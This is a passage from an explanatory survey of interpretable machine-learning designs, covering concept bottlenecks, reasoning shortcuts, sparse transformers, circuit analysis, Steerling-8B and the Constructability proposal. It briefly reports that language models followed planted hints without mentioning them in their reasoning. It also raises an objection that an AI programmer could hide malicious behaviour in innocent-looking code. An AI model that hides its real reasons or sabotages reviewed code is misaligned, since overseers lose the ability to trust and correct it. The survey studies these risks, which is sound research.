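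Leakage has to be measured separately from accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examines pairs of models that predict concepts and answers about equally well but leak different amounts. The measurements also have weaknesses. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a leakage measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on which classifier is used to compute it.

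Removing all leakage can also make a model much worse. If two species have the same recorded attributes, no function of those attributes can tell them apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that a strict bottleneck can substantially reduce accuracy in such cases. The model needs other information to separate the species, but it would be more honest to send that information through a separate, unnamed channel than to hide it in the value of "red beak".

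### Right answers from swapped bits

A fixed rule allows less leakage, since training can't teach it to treat 0.85 and 0.95 as codes for different species. But training can still change what a concept means. Concept labels are expensive, so designers usually train neuro-symbolic predictors on the final answers alone and rely on the rule to give the concepts their meaning. Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when such a model gets the answers right with the wrong concepts.

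Suppose a network reads two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the model applies XOR to what it reads. Training tells the network only whether the final answer is correct. It could learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Bits in the pictures | Bits the network reports | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
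| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives the right answer for every input even though all its concepts are wrong. More data can't correct the concepts, because the table already contains every possible input. Wentworth's complaint that a model's mathematics doesn't depend on its labels is literally true here.

A network that looks at both pictures together can take even more shortcuts. It can report either 0, 0 or 1, 1 for each of the two matching pairs, and either 0, 1 or 1, 0 for each of the two mixed pairs. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each picture separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1. Reporting 0 for every picture, for example, would make every XOR 0, which is wrong for the mixed pairs.

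If *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a network that sees the whole input can map them to each other in $M^M$ ways. For the car, three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop", so there are 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 mappings, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

### Adding digits and driving a car

In digit addition, a standard test for these models, the network receives two handwritten digits, and the only training label is their sum. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set of two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could misread the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

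Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove the ambiguity. The first forces the network to classify the 5 correctly. This determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 then determines the 2.

Shortcuts also occur in practice. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), standard DeepProbLog had an average F1 score of 4% for its concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition. (The F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.) On Kand-Logic, a set of logic puzzles about shapes, DeepProbLog scored 25%.

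The BDD-OIA driving dataset consists of pictures from cameras in cars. Because the rule requires a stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a model can confuse the two and still stop whenever it should. This confusion can cause harm if someone reuses the detector with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance whose rule lets it pass red lights in an emergency. If the detector labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road.

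### When right answers guarantee right concepts

Marconato and colleagues give conditions under which a model that answers perfectly must also have correct concepts. The input has to determine the true concepts, the concepts have to determine the answer, and the supplied rule has to be correct. No mapping from true concepts to wrong ones may reproduce all the training answers. Finally, a model that divides its probability between two combinations of concepts with different answers must be less certain of its answer than if it had put all its probability on one combination. DeepProbLog meets this last condition.

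The requirement about mappings is the difficult one. A rule meets it if every combination of concepts gives a different answer. For two yes/no concepts, $2C_1 + C_2$ does this, with the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, whereas $C_1 \lor C_2$ gives the same answer for three of the four combinations. Few useful rules give a different answer for every combination, since they usually have many more combinations than answers.

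A weaker condition is enough when the same network reads each part of the input separately. Repeating one concept value in every part must give a different answer for each value. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums, but XOR does not, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give 0. For rules that meet it, the upper bound on the concept error is proportional to the *k*-th root of the answer error, where *k* is the number of parts. With two digits, cutting the share of wrong sums by a factor of 100 lowers the upper bound on the share of wrong digits by only a factor of 10.

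A program called countrss can estimate before training how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding with certainty whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also shows that ruling out swaps between two values does not rule out all shortcuts, because three or more values might still rotate, with each taking the next one's name.

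The most reliable test after training is to compare the detected concepts with human labels. Another measure, concept collapse, is the share of possible concept values that the network never uses. A network that output only four of the ten digits would have a collapse of 0.6. The swapped bits have a collapse of zero, so this measure would not detect them.

### Remedies and the labels they need

The following remedies appear in the survey by Marconato and colleagues.

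| Remedy | Cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Many labels, in the worst case for every combination of concepts | The network may guess wrongly on unlabelled combinations |
| Label a few typical examples (prototypes) | As little as one label per concept | Examples of a concept must resemble each other |
| Train on a second task | A second answer for each input | Some pairs of tasks still allow shortcuts |
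| Add rules | No labels, but expert knowledge | Some rules, such as addition, can't change |
| Require the network to redraw the input from its concepts | No labels, but a larger model | Swapped names remain possible |
| Read each object separately | No concept labels, but a way to isolate objects | The XOR swap remains |

Asking for the product as well as the sum in the two-example digit task leaves an incorrect reading, although Marconato and colleagues, who suggest this, claim that only the correct one remains. A network that reads the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, since neither depends on the order. The second task shows which two digits are present, but another example, such as 5 + 5 = 10, is needed to tell which is which.

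Prototypes give the best results when few labels are available. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, the network assigns each input to the concept whose labelled examples it most resembles. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic. Both datasets consist of clean, artificial images in which examples of the same concept look alike. The method also improved concepts on the driving data, but according to the survey, none of the remedies tested on that data, including concept labels, prevented every shortcut. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, although they sometimes get basic concepts wrong.

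If shortcuts remain, a model can at least show which concepts are doubtful. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 detectors, encouraging them to get the answers right in different ways. In the driving example, the detectors would agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so a user would know to distrust the last two. The method needs no concept labels, and the disagreements show where a few labels would be most useful.

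A single detector that treats concepts as independent usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty. For the bits 1 and 0, it should split its probability between "1, 0" and "0, 1". But if it gives each bit a 50% probability of being 1, it gives "1, 1" a probability of 25%, which leads to the wrong answer. NeSyDM, a newer method that fills in the concepts step by step, avoids the independence assumption with one model.

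### An exact rule about misnamed things

When the car with the confused detector stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there was a red light and that red lights require stopping. The part about the rule is faithful in both the behavioural and the explanatory sense, because the model applied exactly that rule to its red-light variable, but the claim that there was a red light is false. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same defect, because it would be about a variable called "pedestrian", not people in the road.

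The bird classifier has the opposite weakness. People labelled its 312 attributes, which gives direct evidence for their names, apart from any leakage, but its rules only approximate the network that combines the attributes. A designer could have both labelled concepts and exact rules by training the detector on concept labels and then executing the rules. That would require a known rule and a large budget for labels. Reasoning shortcuts matter mainly because designers hoped to do without those labels.

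## Language models designed to be interpretable

A language model has to continue any text, one word or piece of a word (a token) at a time, which is a much more open-ended task than choosing among 200 bird species. Nobody can write the rules for this in advance, and learned trees and rule sets have so far performed much worse at it than neural networks. Most attempts to make language models interpretable therefore keep the neural network and restrict how it computes.

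The reasoning a language model writes before its answer is not a substitute for interpretable design. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. The models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

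### Transformers that convert into programs

Current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform each list separately. The individual entries in a list, called channels, usually have no clear meaning.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) removed much of this freedom in *Learning Transformer Programs*. In their models, the list consists of separate variables, each with a limited set of possible values. An attention head reads two of these variables and learns a table that maps each value of one to a value of the other. It then picks one matching token and copies information from it into a new variable. To reverse a list of six letters, for example, a head could learn to match position 1 with position 6 and position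 2 with position 5. The choices are soft during training and hard afterwards, as in logic gate networks, so a converter can turn the finished model into Python code that computes the same thing.

These Transformer Programs learned to sort short lists, recognise correctly matched brackets, find names in sentences and classify short texts, about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. None of these tasks requires writing open-ended text. The learned variables have automatically generated names that refer to things like the output of a particular attention head, so a reader of the code still has to work out what the variables mean.

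### Setting most of the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every channel.

After every training step, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. All the weights are in use at first, and the number kept falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A milder limit allows about a quarter of the activations, such as the outputs of neurons, to be nonzero. The model also includes a dense table of how likely each of the 2,048 tokens is to follow any given token. The table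 has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

To find out how a model does something, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do it. Every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, gets an on/off switch. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

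The circuits passed two tests. They were sufficient, because the model could still do the task with every node outside them fixed at its average. They were also necessary, because the model failed when only the circuits' few nodes were turned off.

### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works as follows (the numbers are invented):

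1. A neuron near the start of the network detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Its output is high on that token and near zero on the others.
2. Another neuron detects the type of mark. Its output is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one.
3. When the string is about to end, a later attention head uses the first neuron's output to decide where to look. Suppose the opening mark scores 5 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. The softmax then gives the opening mark $e^5/(e^5 + 20)$, or about 88% of the attention.
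4. The head copies the type of mark, weighted by attention. For a double mark this gives 0.88, which raises the score of a closing double mark. For a single mark it gives −0.88, which raises the score of a single one.

A person could work through this circuit by hand. But the names "quote detector" and "quote type" come from studying it on this task, and the same parts may do other things in other contexts. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training text and found that only some kept a single meaning.

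They tested their understanding of another circuit more severely. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After ten tokens, a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 2/40 = 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit treats the list as flat.

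The explanation therefore predicts a mistake on long lists, and the complete model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. It also added a bracket too many when a comment before a flat list contained unmatched brackets. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. Predicting new failures is better evidence for an explanation than matching outputs on the task used to find it.

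These successes involve three circuits that Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in OpenAI's sparse coding model, a small sparse model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the surviving weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense model.

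### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing more weights makes the circuits even smaller but worsens the model's predictions. Adding channels and neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both circuit size and prediction, because the same number of connections can be spread across more channels and neurons.

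A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Hardware is part of the reason, since an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

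They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model and "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some things similarly, but not that they compute everything the same way.

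The ablation tests are also not conclusive. Fixing a node at its average is a milder change than giving it the values it takes on other texts, as a stricter test called causal scrubbing does. Causal scrubbing also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Many nodes fail this because they carry information in how strongly they are on, as well as whether they are on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

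### AND, OR and ADDER gates in an ordinary transformer

A search for the smallest circuit can also miss backup paths. If two paths through a network do the same job, the search will drop one because either is enough. Gao and colleagues' test of necessity helps with this problem, since an intact backup path would have kept the model working after they removed the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in GPT-2 small, an ordinary dense transformer, by treating its connections as inputs to logic gates.

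The method compares two versions of a text. In the clean version, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted version, Alice gives the drink, and the next word is no longer clear. Noising runs the model on the clean version and replaces some internal values with those from the corrupted version. Denoising does the reverse. In both cases, a connection belongs in the circuit if replacing its value changes the output.

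Suppose a component *B* receives signals from $A_1$ and $A_2$. Both signals are present in the clean run and absent in the corrupted one. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces only $A_1$. An ADDER gate adds its inputs.

| Gate | Noising: $A_1$ absent, $A_2$ present | Denoising: $A_1$ present, $A_2$ absent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | *B* switches off, so the input matters | *B* stays off, so the input seems irrelevant |
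| OR | *B* stays on, so the input seems irrelevant | *B* switches on, so the input matters |
| ADDER | *B* falls | *B* rises |

Noising therefore misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. A search that removes connections one at a time finds part of the missed gate. With an OR gate, for example, noising $A_1$ changes nothing, so the search discards $A_1$. Noising $A_2$ then switches *B* off, so the search keeps $A_2$. Which input the search keeps depends on the order in which it tests them.

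Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. They tried this with three search methods on three language tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from GPT-2 damaged its performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The combined circuits also varied less between runs.

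Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and both were more faithful than those from denoising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a clear gain over noising alone makes it hard to show a practical advantage. Their theory predicts this result, because one working path through an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output, though someone who wants to switch a behaviour off also needs to find the second path.

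On the task with Mary and John, the OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, and the AND gates joined components with different functions, which is a sensible pattern. However, the gate labels describe how the network responds to one contrast between texts, not fixed gates inside it. If the two texts swap roles, noising becomes denoising, and every AND becomes an OR. An XOR gate would be labeled an ADDER, since changing either input changes its output.

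### A layer of named concepts in Steerling-8B

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale by making only the last step of their model, Steerling-8B, readable. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and generates text in blocks instead of strictly one token at a time.

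Just before the output, a concept layer splits the model's list of numbers *h* into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers about 33,000 named concepts, each with an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a fixed direction $K_i$. The second sum covers about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and the residual ε is what the two sums leave out. The final step is linear, so each part adds a definite amount to the score of every possible next token. For the word "landlord", a concept for tenancy law might add 2.0, the unnamed concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.5, for a total score of 4.0.

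Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input. If the predicted change in a token's score is $\hat{\Delta}$ and the actual change is Δ, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ must be at most a chosen tolerance ξ.
- **Validity.** The change must be of a kind that training covered. Otherwise, the result may only show how the model reacts to something strange.

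The concept layer satisfies agreement exactly. Setting the activation for tenancy law to zero, with the other parts held fixed, lowers the score of "landlord" from 4.0 to 2.0. Such edits are valid only if activations stay within the range the model normally uses. For changes to the input, Madsen and colleagues rely on masking. Replacing a word with a mask is a fair way to remove it from Steerling's input because masks appeared throughout the model's training, but an ordinary language model has no equivalent.

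The three parts would add up to *h* even if the concepts were useless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. To address this, Madsen and colleagues train the model to rely less on the residual. The guarantee of exact agreement covers only edits to the concept layer. When they steer the model's writing towards a concept, they also add the concept's direction in earlier layers, where its effect is not a simple sum.

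Madsen and colleagues' method for scoring input words has a similar gap. It gradually changes the numbers representing each word from those of the mask to those of the word, and adds up the effects along the way. They describe this as a path of states that the model trained on, but training included only the two ends, not tokens partway between a mask and a word.

### Are Steerling's concepts used, and are their names true?

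For a model to have what Madsen and colleagues call inherent interpretability, its concepts must be part of the computation, their names must be accurate, and they must account for a large enough share of the prediction. Leakage violates the condition that names be accurate.

The names come from an automated process. A language model tagged 44 million passages with about 14 million different tags, and a program grouped the tags into concepts with names and descriptions. A smaller model then labelled the training text. In a pilot study, people saw only the words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and wrong but similar names 2.72. The automatic names therefore fit the groups of words well, but these ratings don't show whether Steerling's internal variables match the names.

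Madsen and colleagues measured this and three other properties. They also predicted each result from a series of smaller models.

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (low is good) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (low is good) | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Share of the output from concepts, not the residual (high is good) | 0.915 | 0.876 |
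| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The detection error is less impressive than it looks because it is averaged over all 33,000 concepts, most of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage contains 10 concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.003.

The share of 0.876 includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit to a score, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the share would be 7/8 = 0.875, but only 1/8 of the total would come from named concepts. The last measure is the most direct check on the names, but a language model did the rating, and many matches could still be poor with an average of 3.77.

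All four measures improved with more computation in the smaller models, which suggests that a concept layer may become more useful as models grow. But everything before that layer is an ordinary transformer and remains opaque, as in the neural-backed trees. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

### Cost and distance from the leading models

The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer at several sizes and concluded that it lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. They also report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as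 much computation. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which was founded to build interpretable models and so has a commercial interest in these results. Adebayo, the paper's last author, is the company's chief executive. His essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) also claims that suppressing certain concepts cut Steerling's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. The company has published the model's weights and code, so outsiders can test both claims.

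Neither approach has produced a model close to the most capable ones of late 2026. Steerling-8B's benchmark results compare it with open models of its own size, and its training used about 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly a quarter of the usual estimate for GPT-3 (2020). Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models will reach the level of GPT-3, but they consider it infeasible to train one at the frontier. The concept layer has better prospects, since Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. However, nobody can tell from an 8-billion-parameter model whether its concepts would still cover what a far more capable model does.

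### Writing plain code instead of training a model

Constructability, a more radical approach that a group of AI safety researchers proposed in 2024, uses language models only to write an AI system as ordinary code. The models submit each improvement as a pull request, a proposed edit that people and other programs read and test before accepting. Only the reviewed code goes into use. The group would build many specialised systems this way instead of one general agent, and would allow small neural networks for narrow tasks where code alone isn't good enough.

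The best precedent for language models designed to be interpretable is the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, its rating rose from about 2,750 to 3,530 while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. Language models have also written short reward functions for training robots that worked better than ones written by human experts, and a system called Voyager learned to play Minecraft by writing functions that people can read.

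Chess has simple rules, however, and the proposal's supporters admit they don't know whether plain code could match neural networks at Go or language. To argue that it might, they estimate how much a person can learn. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. If each concept took ten lines of code, they would all fit into 100 million lines, about as many as in Apple's macOS. But reading that much code at one line per second would take more than three years without a break. The proposal therefore relies on AI systems to help review the code, which means people would have to trust those systems.

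The prototype recognises daisy-like flowers in photographs. A large neural network first divides each picture into segments. Small networks then detect petals and the disk at the centre of a flower, and another combines their results to find flower heads. The complete system was right 76% of the time on a set with equal numbers of flowers and other pictures, compared with 92% for a single small network trained in the usual way. Language models were too unreliable to sort the segments for training, so the researchers sorted them by hand. The prototype shows that a task can be split into named parts, though with considerably lower accuracy. It doesn't test the main claim, because its parts are neural networks instead of plain code.

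One critic wanted a prototype that works with text, such as a program that writes children's stories with some guarantee about how the characters treat each other. Another objection is that a capable AI programmer might hide harmful behaviour in code that looks innocent, a possibility the proposal sets aside as a working assumption. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that pass inspection but do something malicious, often through what looks like an ordinary mistake, so a reviewer who wants to rule out every such trick has to rule out every bug. Strict coding rules, such as those at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that require a provable limit on almost every loop, make bugs easier to find but also restrict how the programmer can write the system.
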